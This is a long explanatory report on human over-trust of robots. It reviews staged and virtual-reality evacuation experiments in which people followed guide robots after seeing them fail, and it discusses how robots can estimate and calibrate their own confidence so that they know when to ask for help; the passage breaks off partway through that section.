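# Designing robots that reduce harmful over-trust

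## What is over-trust, and when is following a robot a mistake?

A fire alarm sounds in an office building, and a person opens a meeting-room door onto a smoky hallway, where a robot points one way and the emergency exit sign points the other. Robinette, Li and colleagues staged a similar scene with artificial smoke to test whether people would follow the robot (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016).

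Over-trusting a robot means expecting it to be more reliable than it is, or its errors to be less harmful than they are. Someone who follows a robot into danger may have over-trusted it. The problem can arise wherever people let a machine make a judgement for them, as with guide robots in public buildings, robots that help with health routines at home, and cars that steer themselves for part of a journey. Engineers and psychologists encountered it earlier in autopilots and factory controls, and most of the vocabulary, which is still unsettled, comes from that work. *Overtrusting robots* (2021), a research agenda that grew out of a robotics workshop, described the field as lacking a shared framework for over-trust, and *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) still found no consensus on the definition of trust.

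### Trust, reliance and reliability

This report follows *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a robot's advice or leaving a task to it. Lee and See link the two using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

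Reliability is a property of the robot, the share of cases of a given kind in which it is right. The kind of case matters because a guide robot might be right on 99 of 100 trips down a clear hallway but on only half of its trips through smoke. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish trust, which is a fact about the person, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the robot in a particular setting.

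Trust calibration means raising or lowering a person's trust to match the robot's actual reliability. Lee and See distinguish three ways trust can fail to match. It may be too high or too low, which is poor calibration in the narrow sense. It may also have poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust, as when a person's expectation rises from 85% to 90% while the robot's true reliability rises from 50% to 99%. Finally, trust may lack functional specificity, if the person doesn't distinguish the robot's navigation from its speech, or temporal specificity, if they don't distinguish its performance this minute from its performance last month. Such a person can judge the robot's average reliability correctly and still be badly wrong about a particular case.

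Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, named two failures of reliance, misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to biased decisions and lapses in monitoring. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. After its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the benefit.

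Psychologists use a related term, automation bias, for the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over contradictory information, even when that information is correct. It can cause errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong instruction, as when a person follows the robot past the exit sign. It can also cause errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because no machine flagged it. Over-trust is one cause of automation bias, but people also rely on machines to save effort.

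### Over-trust as a mistake about risk

*A theoretical conceptualization for overtrust* (Wagner and Nayyar, 2018) describes over-trust as trust that does not match the true risk, where risk is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A person over-trusts a robot by underestimating the harm that following it could cause, the probability that its advice is faulty, or both. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition in its experiments.

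This definition makes over-trust an error in the person's estimate of the robot, and one bad outcome is weak evidence of such an error. Suppose a robot picks a safe exit 95 times in 100, people on their own pick one 80 times in 100, and everybody knows both figures. About 50 of every 1,000 people who follow the robot come to harm, compared with about 200 of every 1,000 who ignore it. The 50 judged the robot correctly and were unlucky, but an investigator who met only those 50 might well conclude that people trust robots too much.

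High trust is not a fault in itself. Lee and See report that people with a strong general tendency to trust others are no more gullible than other people. They also cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See call the result unexpected and tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

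High trust is also hard to tell from excessive trust in more recent work. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) asked participants to consider a home healthcare robot that contradicted a person's memory. They tended to side with the robot, and most often attributed the conflict to the person misremembering or overlooking something. The paper interprets this as a tendency towards over-trust. That may be right, but people do forget whether they took a pill, and siding with the robot is a mistake only if its record is less reliable than participants assumed.

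### When following is the right choice

*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) uses game theory to turn the idea of risk into a formal test of whether a situation calls for trust. A person chooses between a trusting action, whose result depends on what the robot does, and another action whose result does not. The situation calls for trust only if the person does best by trusting a robot that succeeds, worst by trusting one that fails, and somewhere in between by choosing the other action. Wagner and colleagues then calculate the risk of trusting as the possible loss times its probability, and compare it with the person's aversion to risk.

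In their scheme, declining to trust carries no risk. That is true of one of their examples, the trust fall, where one person leans backwards for another to catch and is safe if they stay upright. But in a fire, a person who ignores the robot and heads for the marked exit may find that it is also blocked. For an evacuation, the comparison should therefore include the possible loss from not following the robot as well as from following it.

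Let *r* be the probability that the robot's exit is safe, and *a* the probability that the exit the person would otherwise take is safe. Following the robot ends in harm with probability 1 − *r*, and going the other way ends in harm with probability 1 − *a*. Weight each probability by how bad the harm would be on that route, and following is right only when

(1 − *r*) × loss(robot's exit) < (1 − *a*) × loss(own exit)

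The two probabilities don't have to add up to one, because both exits may be safe, or neither. If the losses are equal, they cancel and the rule becomes *r* > *a*, so a person should follow the robot when its exit is more likely to be safe than their own.

Suppose a person believes that *r* is 0.95 when it is actually 0.60. They know that their own exit is safe with probability 0.80, and the losses are equal. They follow the robot because they think this cuts their chance of harm from 0.20 to 0.05, but following it actually doubles that chance to 0.40.

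A person can over-trust a robot and still be right to follow it. If the robot's true reliability in the example were 0.85, the person who believes it is 0.95 would still over-trust it, but following would be correct because 0.85 is above the 0.80 threshold set by the alternative. The over-estimate does harm only when it leads the person to follow a robot whose true reliability is below that threshold. People can also over-rely on a robot without over-trusting it. Someone who knows that *r* is 0.60 will follow the robot if they wrongly think their own exit has only an even chance of being safe, and accurate information about the robot's reliability would not correct that mistake.

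Following the robot can also be a mistake even when its exit is more likely to be safe, if a failure there would do more harm. If *r* is 0.90 and *a* is 0.80, but the robot's route runs so close to the fire that a failure there is three times as bad, the expected loss from following is 0.10 × 3 = 0.30, against 0.20 for the other exit. A person who considered only how often the robot was right would choose wrongly. The part of Wagner and Nayyar's definition that concerns harm covers this case.

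The rule is therefore quite hard to apply. A person needs to know how reliable the robot is in this smoke and this building, not just on average over its lifetime, and how that compares with the alternative. The value of *a* can also change, because the robot's advice is itself evidence about the other exit. If the robot has working smoke sensors and points away from the marked exit, that exit may be the one on fire. A person should lower *a* to the degree that they have reason to think the robot can detect such things, so *a* depends partly on how good the robot is.

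Few people in a hallway have enough information to make that judgement. Lee and See list three kinds of information on which people can base trust in automation: performance (what the machine has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Someone who met a guide robot ten minutes ago has seen very little of its performance and probably knows nothing about its process, so they can rely only on its purpose. They can reasonably infer that since somebody put a guide robot in this building, it can presumably guide, but that inference gives them no estimate of *r*.

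### How researchers measure over-trust

Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude. On the 12-item form in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), people rate statements such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable" from 1 to 7. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to make scores on a nine-item scale easier to interpret by matching them to phrases. They collected answers from 711 people about facial recognition for policing and from 227 about biometric payment, after showing each group a short video. They recommend generally aiming for moderate-to-high trust and treat "I trust it completely" as a sign of possible over-trust.

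Trust scores and reliability are measured in different units, so nobody can subtract a reliability of 60% from a trust score of six out of seven. A score can point to over-trust only when someone also knows how reliable the system is. Complete trust would be accurate for a machine that is right in practically every case, while even moderate trust may be too much for one that is right half the time.

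Trust questionnaires also differ in what they measure. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two. In one, people estimated what percentage of the time the robot was reliable, which researchers can compare with the true percentage. The other included items such as whether the robot's way of moving made the person uneasy. This second scale had a very high Cronbach's alpha (0.95), which means that the answers to its items were closely correlated, but such items can still measure comfort more than expected reliability. The researchers interpreted both scales alongside people's behaviour.

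The most direct behavioural measure of over-trust is how far people follow a robot's bad advice. Holbrook and colleagues put participants in a simulated shooting in a virtual building. A robot recommends hiding even though exits are nearby, then tries to lead the participant towards a distant exit near the shooter, while simulated bystanders escape through the nearer ones. The further participants follow the robot's guidance, the higher their over-trust score.

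Following the robot would not prove much by itself, so the design includes safeguards. In a comparison condition, the robot announces that it will power down, so researchers can see what people do without its advice. Before the crisis, participants also tour a peaceful building, where the robot tells them to roam as they like. This is meant to rule out the possibility that they follow the robot only because they think the simulation requires it. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that lead participants to do what they believe the researcher wants.

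A third measure suits tasks with many separate decisions. Researchers mix right and wrong advice and measure the share of the wrong advice that people accept. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives the usual definition of over-reliance behind this measure, which is adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to the system when delegation is undesirable. A high share does not always show over-trust, because a person who cannot tell the robot's good advice from its bad advice may be right to accept all of it, as with the 50 unlucky evacuees. Accepting wrong advice is better evidence of over-trust when the person could see contrary information, as Holbrook's participants could.

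People's reported trust in a robot often doesn't match their decision to follow it. Wagner and colleagues ran online maze games in which a robot offered to guide the player, who could earn a bonus of up to a dollar for exiting quickly. After a round with a bad guide, players tended to report less trust, yet many used the robot again in the next maze. Their comments suggested that they thought a poor guide was better than none. When the researchers presented the same maze as an emergency that the player's character might not survive, players' choices matched their reported trust more closely. The decision to follow the robot fell by 50% after one failure, compared with 30% in the bonus version.

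People's answers about trust can also be shaped by what they have just done. After a staged fire evacuation, 81% of participants told Wagner and colleagues that following the robot meant they trusted it, but the researchers suspect that participants inferred this trust from their own behaviour. Many had not noticed the exit sign, and following a robot is weak evidence of trust when a person sees no other way out.

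Lee and See anticipated much of this in 2004. People may trust a machine but not use it because they lack the time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also influence behaviour separately from trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* adds other motives for relying on a system, such as saving time and exploring what it can do. A display that lowers trust scores may therefore not change whether people follow the robot, so a test of such a display has to record what people do.

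### The opposite error

Refusing to follow a robot that is right can be just as harmful. In the reverse of the earlier example, the robot's exit is safe with probability 0.95, but the person believes the probability is 0.60. Their own exit is again safe with probability 0.80, so they take it, and their chance of harm is 0.20 instead of the 0.05 they would have faced by following the robot.

Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse most often to false alarms, which arise when designers ignore how rare the danger is. For example, a detector might catch 99% of fires and sound falsely on 1% of days without one. In a building that has one fire in a thousand days, it will sound about eleven times over that period, and about ten of those alarms will be false. A robot that announced its doubts too often could similarly teach people to ignore it. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) note in *A Framework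 of Automation Use* that human operators often under-use automated aids and often rely on them too much, so people don't divide neatly into the credulous and the suspicious.

Any remedy for over-trust can make this second error more likely. For example, a robot might give 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong, to people who accept all of it, so 20 decisions go wrong. A new warning makes them reject half of the wrong advice, but also 16 of the 80 right pieces. If rejecting right advice does as much harm as accepting wrong advice, the warning has made things worse, with 26 wrong decisions instead of 20. A study that counted only the wrong advice people accepted would record a fall from 20 to 10.

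## Do people follow a robot that has just shown it is unreliable?

People learn most directly that a robot is unreliable by watching it fail. If they see a guide robot get lost and still follow it when a fire starts, a designer has reason to doubt that a small display of uncertainty would stop them. Researchers have tested whether people do this in staged fires, virtual reality and browser games, and their results conflict.

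### The staged fire at Georgia Tech

The best-known test, the staged fire in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, began with a calm guidance task. According to Georgia Tech's 2016 press release, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side to a conference room. Most volunteers were college students, and none knew the study's real purpose or that a hidden researcher was steering the robot. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, the robot went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before it reached the right one.

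Participants then sat in the conference room with the door closed, completed a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot again, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through, which was marked with exit signs, was in another direction.

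All 26 participants in the study followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. Paul Robinette, who ran the study, said the team had expected people not to follow a robot that had guided them badly.

The researchers then tried more blatant failures on another 16 people. For some of them, the robot stopped moving during the calm part, and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. For others, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room that had furniture in the way and no visible exit. Most people in the dark-room group did not leave the way they had come in, which was the safe option. Even so, Georgia Tech reported that participants began to question the robot only when it made an obvious error during the emergency.

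Published totals for these smaller groups differ by one person. R&D World (2016) gave Robinette's count for all 42 participants, in which 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Excluding the 26 people in the main experiment, all of whom followed the robot, leaves 16, of whom 11 followed, two waited and three left. Wagner and colleagues later wrote that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail "followed or stood by" it, so only two can have walked away. That wording matters more than the one-person difference, because someone who stands next to a robot in a smoky hallway may be waiting for help or may not know what to do.

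Thirteen people is a small sample for concluding that failure makes no difference. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had got lost, all 13 people in a group would still follow it about one time in 18. Trust may also have fallen, but not enough to change what anyone did.

It's also unclear that following the robot was a mistake. Smoke filled the hallway participants had entered through, so they had some reason to think that exit was no longer safe. In the rule *r* > *a*, the smoke lowers *a*, while a detour on the way to a meeting room is weak evidence about *r*. Someone with no other information might sensibly have tried the back of the building. The dark-room group is better evidence of over-trust, because those participants could see that the robot was pointing somewhere without an exit, but they were only some of the 16.

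### Fire and gunfire in virtual reality

Colin Holbrook and Tyler Marghetis at the University of California, Merced, have since led a much larger test in virtual reality. News outlets reported its results in December 2026. Holbrook and colleagues had described an earlier version of the design in 2023.

*화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026), a report for the Korean news site Insight, describes a virtual world that began with a detailed copy of the real laboratory. As the robot led participants around, it took two wrong turns and admitted both mistakes. Participants then faced either a fire or a shooting. In the fire, a device around their neck gave off the smell of smoke and a heater warmed them. In the shooting, they heard recorded screams and breaking glass. The robot announced an emergency and told them to follow it.

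*За роботом хоть в огонь*, an article in the Russian newspaper Подмосковье сегодня, reported that 298 students took part and that 59% of those who received dangerous directions followed them. 홍 gives the same percentage and adds that these people passed safe exits or hiding places on their way towards the flames or gunfire. The 59% excludes a comparison group, for whom the robot powered down and gave no directions. Everyone in that group fled or hid.

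People followed a humanoid robot much more often than a less humanlike one. Both accounts give 69% for the humanoid, while for the other robot the Korean report gives 49% and the Russian one 46–49%. The overall figure of 59% is the average of 69% and 49%, which is consistent with two groups of equal size. If the 298 students were split into three equal groups, each had about 100 people, and chance alone would rarely produce a 20-point gap between groups of that size. The cause of the gap is less clear. According to Подмосковье сегодня, the humanoid also gestured actively, so people may have responded to its movements as much as to its shape.

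Every robot in this experiment made the same two errors. The results therefore show how many people will follow a robot that has just failed, but not whether the failures made people less likely to follow it. To test that, researchers need a second group whose robot has made no errors.

### Experiments in which failure reduced following

Wagner and colleagues' online maze games did include such a group, and *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes them in full. Before entering a maze, each player chose whether to take a robot guide. The robot then either led them to the exit within about 30 seconds, wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or drove to the wrong corner and stopped. Players then made the same choice for a second maze.

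A single failure clearly mattered in the version that players read as an emergency. Of the 30 players who had met the efficient robot, 29 used it again, compared with about half of the 60 who had met a bad one. In the version with a cash bonus, 25 of 30 used the efficient robot again and 42 of 60 used the bad one again, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Use fell by 30% after a failure in the bonus version, but use of the efficient robot also fell by 17%, so the failure may not explain the whole fall. Some of the players who stopped using the efficient robot had no complaint about it and just wanted to try the maze by themselves.

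Players reacted in much the same way to the robot that wandered and the robot that stopped, but they could recognise both failures. In pilot tests, the researchers had discarded several other failures because players didn't notice them. Some people spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was. Others watched a robot repeatedly collide with a wall without understanding that it was stuck. A bad record can only lower trust if people can tell that it is bad, and even a robot going in circles may look thorough to a newcomer.

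The table sets these results beside the two emergency experiments.

| Experiment | Followed after a failure | Followed after good guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Staged fire (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*) | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Online maze with a cash bonus (Robinette and colleagues) | 42 of 60 | 25 of 30 |
| Online maze as an emergency (Robinette and colleagues) | about 30 of 60 | 29 of 30 |
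| Virtual-reality fire or shooting (Подмосковье сегодня) | 59% | no such group |

In all of these experiments, many people followed a robot after it had failed. The rate in the emergency maze is close to the rate for the less humanlike robots at UC Merced, although the maze figures count only players who had already chosen the robot once and were probably more willing than average to follow it. The main disagreement is over whether a failure changes behaviour. The evidence that it doesn't comes mostly from the 26 people in the staged fire.

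Differences in the relevance of the failures may partly explain the conflict. The maze robot failed to find the exit, which was exactly what players needed it to do next, while the Georgia Tech robot had failed only to find a meeting room. Relevance can't be the whole explanation, though, because a similar failure did make people less willing to follow a robot in a simulation described by Wagner and colleagues. In that simulation, which closely resembled the staged fire, a robot took people to a meeting in a virtual office, either directly or by a needlessly long route, and then offered to guide them out when an emergency began. People who had been taken the long way were much less likely to follow the robot out.

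In the simulated mazes and virtual office, participants had to decide explicitly whether they wanted the robot's guidance. In the emergency maze, they were also told that about half of people survived without a robot. Nobody asked the Georgia Tech participants to choose. They opened a door onto a smoky hallway and found a robot already pointing. Many of them hadn't seen the exit sign, so they may never have considered that they had a choice. If this explains the difference in how many people followed the robot, making people stop and choose could reduce following a good deal, but none of these experiments varied only whether people were asked.

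A robot's physical presence may be another reason people follow it. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the robot gave the instruction over video. But in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found that when people had to identify enemies in ambiguous images, a robot in the room influenced them no more than the same robot on a screen.

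### Failures outside emergencies

People can also lose trust in a robot and still do what it asks. Salem and colleagues tested this in 2015 with a robot that made odd requests. Participants who had seen the robot make errors rated it less trustworthy but often still carried out its requests. Robinette and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people comply despite errors and that the nature of a request affects whether they comply. They suspect that the players in their own study behaved differently because those players were concentrating on survival.

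A person may carry out a robot's odd request because the request seems harmless, because refusing feels rude, or because they are curious about what will happen. Evidence that the robot is incompetent doesn't necessarily change any of these motives.

People can also regain trust in a robot that is still making mistakes. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people of different ages rated a robot that bathed them and made intentional errors. Ratings of its reliability and technical competence fell when the errors began, then rose almost to their starting level although the errors continued. The researchers could not explain the rise, but they suggest that the bathing robot's errors may have seemed less serious than those of a feeding robot they also tested. People who come to no harm from a robot's mistakes may reasonably conclude that the mistakes don't matter much. That would be correct for bathing,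 but it would be dangerous to assume the same in a task where errors do matter.

Later work shows a lasting effect in at least one setting. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, describe people growing more suspicious of a humanoid that made conversational errors, especially when it was expressive. The Israeli news site סרוגים, in *הבעות פנים ברובוטים*, reported that the expressive robot's influence on its human partners' decisions fell by more than half. Those participants had two error-free sessions to form expectations before the robot made errors, and they were not in an emergency when it did.

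### Did participants trust the robot or the experimenter?

People in these experiments may often have followed the robot for reasons other than trust in it. They may have responded to demand characteristics, such as a sense that the researchers wanted them to follow. They may also have trusted the researchers to keep them safe wherever the robot led.

The Georgia Tech study is open to this objection. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the team told volunteers that it was testing both their reading comprehension and the robot's ability to guide people to a room. This gave volunteers a reason to stay behind the robot even as it drove in circles, and perhaps to treat the evacuation as more of the same test. Some participants later told Wagner and colleagues that the danger was just part of the experiment. Others said they had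 seen and smelled the smoke but didn't feel in immediate danger. People who expect no harm see no risk in following a robot, even an unreliable one.

Some details weaken the sceptic's case. Participants followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic. In one of the smaller groups, the experimenter had also told people in person that the robot was broken, so anyone relying on the experimenter's word should have been wary of it, though they might have assumed that someone had since repaired it.

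Experimenters' warnings had limited effect elsewhere too. In the 2024 image-identification study by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, the robots gave random advice. Researchers told participants beforehand that the robots had limited capabilities and could be wrong, but about two-thirds still changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them, according to UC Merced's announcement, *Study* (2024).

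The virtual-reality design addresses more of the objection. Everyone in the powered-down group fled or hid, so we know participants could find safety in the virtual building and cared enough about the simulated danger to try. We also know that the robot's directions led participants towards the fire or gunfire, since they didn't drift there on their own.

But comparison with the powered-down group can't distinguish trust in the robot from obedience to the study. A participant who had no opinion of the robot and only wanted to do what the researchers had in mind would follow it when told to. If it shut down and left no instruction, they would get out, which is the obvious thing to do in an emergency. A participant who trusted the robot would do the same in both conditions.

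Participants probably did not think the simulation required them to follow the robot, because they were reminded that they could move freely. In Holbrook and colleagues' 2023 design, the robot told participants that they could use any visible exit and asked them to lead the way out of the first building by whichever one they liked. They had therefore already used an exit of their own choosing when the shooting began. The robot also told them that its software was separate from the program that selected buildings and events, which gave them a reason not to treat its directions as instructions from the simulation.

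However, the robot itself gave these reminders, and it did so before the emergency began. A participant who heard "follow me" once the emergency started might well have thought that the new instruction replaced the old one. The consent procedure had also mentioned that life-threatening emergencies could occur, so the more suspicious students may have guessed what the study was about.

The effect of the robot's form is harder to explain as a wish to please the researchers. The researchers and the danger were the same for everyone, yet 69% of people followed the humanoid and about 49% followed the less humanlike robot. A wish to please should have affected both groups equally, unless the humanoid's gestures made it clearer what the researchers seemed to want. The gap of about 20 points is therefore probably due to something about the robot. The 49% who followed the less humanlike robot may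 have been trusting it, going along with the study, or both.

Participants in a virtual fire always know they are sitting safely in a laboratory. In 2023, Holbrook and colleagues were working on suits that stimulate the muscles and skin electrically, so that a simulated injury from a bad choice causes real pain. This would help answer the part of the objection about safety, but participants eager to please the experimenter might put up with some pain too.

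Wagner and colleagues describe a study of people who didn't know they were in an experiment. A robot waited outside a locked dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Groups did so about 70% of the time, and people on their own did so about 80% of the time when the robot looked like a food-delivery machine. Of the 15 people who identified it as a possible bomb threat, 13 let it in anyway. Nobody was following an experimenter's instructions, so deference to robots isn't purely a product of the laboratory. However, holding a door is a much smaller act than walking towards gunfire, and this robot hadn't just failed at anything.

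### Comparing virtual and physical evacuations

These researchers are drawn to virtual reality because emergencies are so difficult to stage. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) point out in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* that a staged emergency has to frighten people enough to affect how they make decisions, but not so much that they panic and hurt themselves. Staged emergencies are also slow and expensive to run, which is part of the reason the Georgia Tech groups were so small. But a virtual experiment is a good substitute only if people behave in it as they would in a physical one.

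*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* tested this directly. The researchers preregistered the study, publicly recording their plan before collecting data so that they couldn't later choose whichever comparison looked best. They recreated in virtual reality an evacuation study that they had run in a real building. In both versions, a participant followed a robot to a room and started reading an article. A fire alarm then sounded, and the robot tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit instead of nearby exits that they knew.

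People's choice of exit, the time they took to leave and their trust in the robot closely matched in the virtual and physical versions. The researchers also used the virtual data to build models of how people move, which predicted people's paths in the physical building with a mean error of 0.42 centimetres.

This is good evidence that a headset can replace a staged evacuation. It also makes it less likely that the UC Merced students followed the robot only because the building was virtual. It is weaker evidence about real fires, because participants in both versions knew they were in a study, and any tendency to please the researchers would affect both equally. The scenario was also milder than a shooting. The result doesn't validate the online mazes, which people played with arrow keys at home. Robinette and colleagues said it was hard to know whether their virtual or their physical experiments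 better reflected behaviour in a real emergency.

### Why people follow

An emergency label may well add to a robot's influence, but a robot doesn't seem to need one for people to follow it. Someone who sees the label "Emergency Guide Robot" might think that getting lost on the way to a meeting was a fault in some other function, and so still rely on the robot in an emergency. Yet about half of the players in the emergency maze abandoned their robot after one failure, even though it also carried a sign identifying it as an evacuation robot. At UC Merced, the 2023 design presented the robot as a guide for people giving feedback on campus buildings. It had just failed twice at that job, and most participants in the later study still followed it.

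Stress could have a similar effect. Wagner and colleagues cite research showing that people in emergencies become passive and accept most instructions, and they suggest that adrenaline may make people focus on the most obvious route and ignore the rest. In the smoky hallway, the most obvious route was the one the robot was pointing to. *The Development of Overtrust* (2021) adds that people in danger may hand responsibility to the robot, much as bystanders in a crowd each leave it to somebody else to act. Holbrook similarly suggests in UC Merced's *How I AI* that people may stop feeling personally responsible when they see the robot as in charge.

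The evidence on stress is mixed. The powered-down group went through the same virtual crisis and all reached safety or hid, so stress didn't leave people unable to act. It could still have drawn their attention to the robot when there was one to follow. But a simulated threat to life made maze players warier from the start. About 70% chose to use the robot in the first emergency maze, compared with 85% in the bonus version, and many explained that they didn't want to trust a machine with their lives. People at a keyboard may not have been really afraid, which would leave room for the stress explanation. Yet some of the participants in the real smoke also said they hadn't felt in immediate danger, and they followed the robot too. Measuring fear would help settle this. The UC Merced system can record pupil size and grip strength, which rise with arousal, and can track whether people look at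 the exit signs.

There is more direct evidence for liking as an explanation. Students who liked the UC Merced robot were more likely to follow it into danger, and Подмосковье сегодня reported that following was related more to liking than to how intelligent they thought the robot was. This is troubling for trust calibration, because correcting someone's estimate of a robot's competence may do little if they aren't acting on that estimate. But the link is only a correlation, and generally agreeable people might both rate a robot as likeable and do as it says. The humanoid's advantage suggests that something about the robot itself has an effect, but to show that liking is the cause, an experiment would have to vary likeability while holding form and gestures constant.

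Finally, people may follow a robot because they don't know where else to go. Maze players who returned to a bad guide often gave this reason, which was sensible in their case. It explains the physical experiments less well, since people usually prefer to leave a building the way they came in, even when an emergency exit is nearer. The Georgia Tech robot led people away from the doorway they had just used, and the UC Merced robot led them past exits they could see. Still, walking through a door once doesn't make it very familiar, and most of these participants had known the building for less than an hour. An office worker who has used the same staircase for years might be much less likely to follow a robot away from it.

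## Can a robot tell when it is likely to be wrong?

In the evacuation experiments, researchers chose the robot's mistakes in advance, so they always knew when its directions were wrong. A guide robot in a real building has no one to tell it when it is wrong, so its software must estimate from its own sensors how likely each direction is to be right. The robot can warn people only about the errors that this estimate detects.

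### Which errors a confidence score can catch

A neural network that recognises objects or chooses actions usually gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1. Whether the score drops before a mistake depends on what causes the mistake.

Noisy sensing is the easiest cause of error to detect. Smoke may hide half of an exit sign from the robot's camera, or a distance sensor may return scattered readings. A network trained on many half-hidden signs usually gives them lower confidence scores.

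A robot has more trouble telling when it is likely to be wrong in situations unlike its training data. A network trained only in clear hallways never had to learn that smoke makes its answers worse. In smoke, it must still divide its probability among the answers it knows, and it may well give 0.95 to a wrong one. Engineers can also measure how far the network's internal state is from any it produced in training. But a robot built for many tasks constantly meets unfamiliar situations and copes with some of them, so *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection, argues that treating everything new as a failure is too strict.

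A robot may misunderstand an instruction and still have a high confidence score. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The camera image is sharp and both bowls are familiar. If the software compares the two readings of the instruction, it will split its probability between them and the score will fall. If it considers only the metal bowl, a high score may just mean that the robot is good at picking up metal bowls.

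Ambiguity therefore needs its own check. *CLUE* (2026) looks for it in how a model matches words to parts of an image. A phrase that fits several objects equally well suggests that the robot should ask which one the user means. Without such a check, models tend to guess. *CLARA* (2026) found that large vision-language models, which take in both images and text, overestimate their ability to interpret vague commands. Results matched users' intentions better when the system asked clarifying questions first, but the researchers have not yet tested the system on a working robot.

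### Checking confidence against accuracy

A robot has calibrated confidence if its stated confidence matches its observed accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it states 80%. To check this, researchers collect many predictions whose outcomes they know, group them by stated confidence, and work out the share that were right in each group. Suppose a guide robot has made 1,000 predictions about which exits are open:

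| Stated confidence | Predictions | Correct | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 118 | 59% |
| 80% | 300 | 237 | 79% |
| 95% | 500 | 400 | 80% |

The robot is well calibrated in the first two groups and overconfident by 15 points in the third. Researchers often summarise such a table by averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each group. Here the average is 8 points, which hides that nearly all of the error is in the third group, where the robot expresses the most confidence and people have the most reason to follow it.

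Newer robots controlled by vision-language-action models (VLAs) often fail this check. A VLA is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into motor commands. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, the first study of calibration in these models, Zollo and Zemel (2025) found that the models' confidence did not match how often they succeeded. They propose two corrections that need little computation. One averages the model's confidence over several rewordings of the same instruction. The other, Platt scaling, fits a curve that converts raw scores into ones closer to the observed accuracy, with a separate curve for each component of the action. *VLAConf* (2026) instead measures how closely the model's internal state resembles the states seen in successful demonstrations, then uses a record of successes and failures to convert that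 resemblance into a probability that the task will succeed.

Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence score useful. A robot that is right on 80% of its trips and announces 80% confidence before every one is perfectly calibrated, but its announcements can't help anyone decide which trips to refuse. Lee and See described the same problem in people's trust as poor resolution. A useful score must also be higher on trips where the robot is more likely to be right. Even then, people may not act sensibly on it.

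A calibration check also holds only for the conditions tested. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend testing robots with noisy sensors, blocked views and conditions outside the training data. They would also check whether the robot stops being cautious once its uncertainty clears up, since constant hesitation makes a robot less useful. For physical safety, they propose a similar test of the robot's worst-case predictions. The robot predicts a lower limit for its safety margin, such as how far a contact force will stay below the level that causes injury. In trials, the actual margin should fall below that limit no more often than the designers allow. If the predicted limit is zero or less, the robot should switch to a fallback.

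### How a robot decides to ask for help

Once a robot has a score, it needs a rule for when to act and when to ask. Ren and colleagues based theirs on conformal prediction, a statistical method they were the first to apply to robots that plan with a language model.

Their system gives the language model a written description of the scene and the instruction, and the model writes four possible next steps. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and presents all five to the model as a multiple-choice question. Each option's score is the probability the model gives to its letter. The researchers score letters instead of whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

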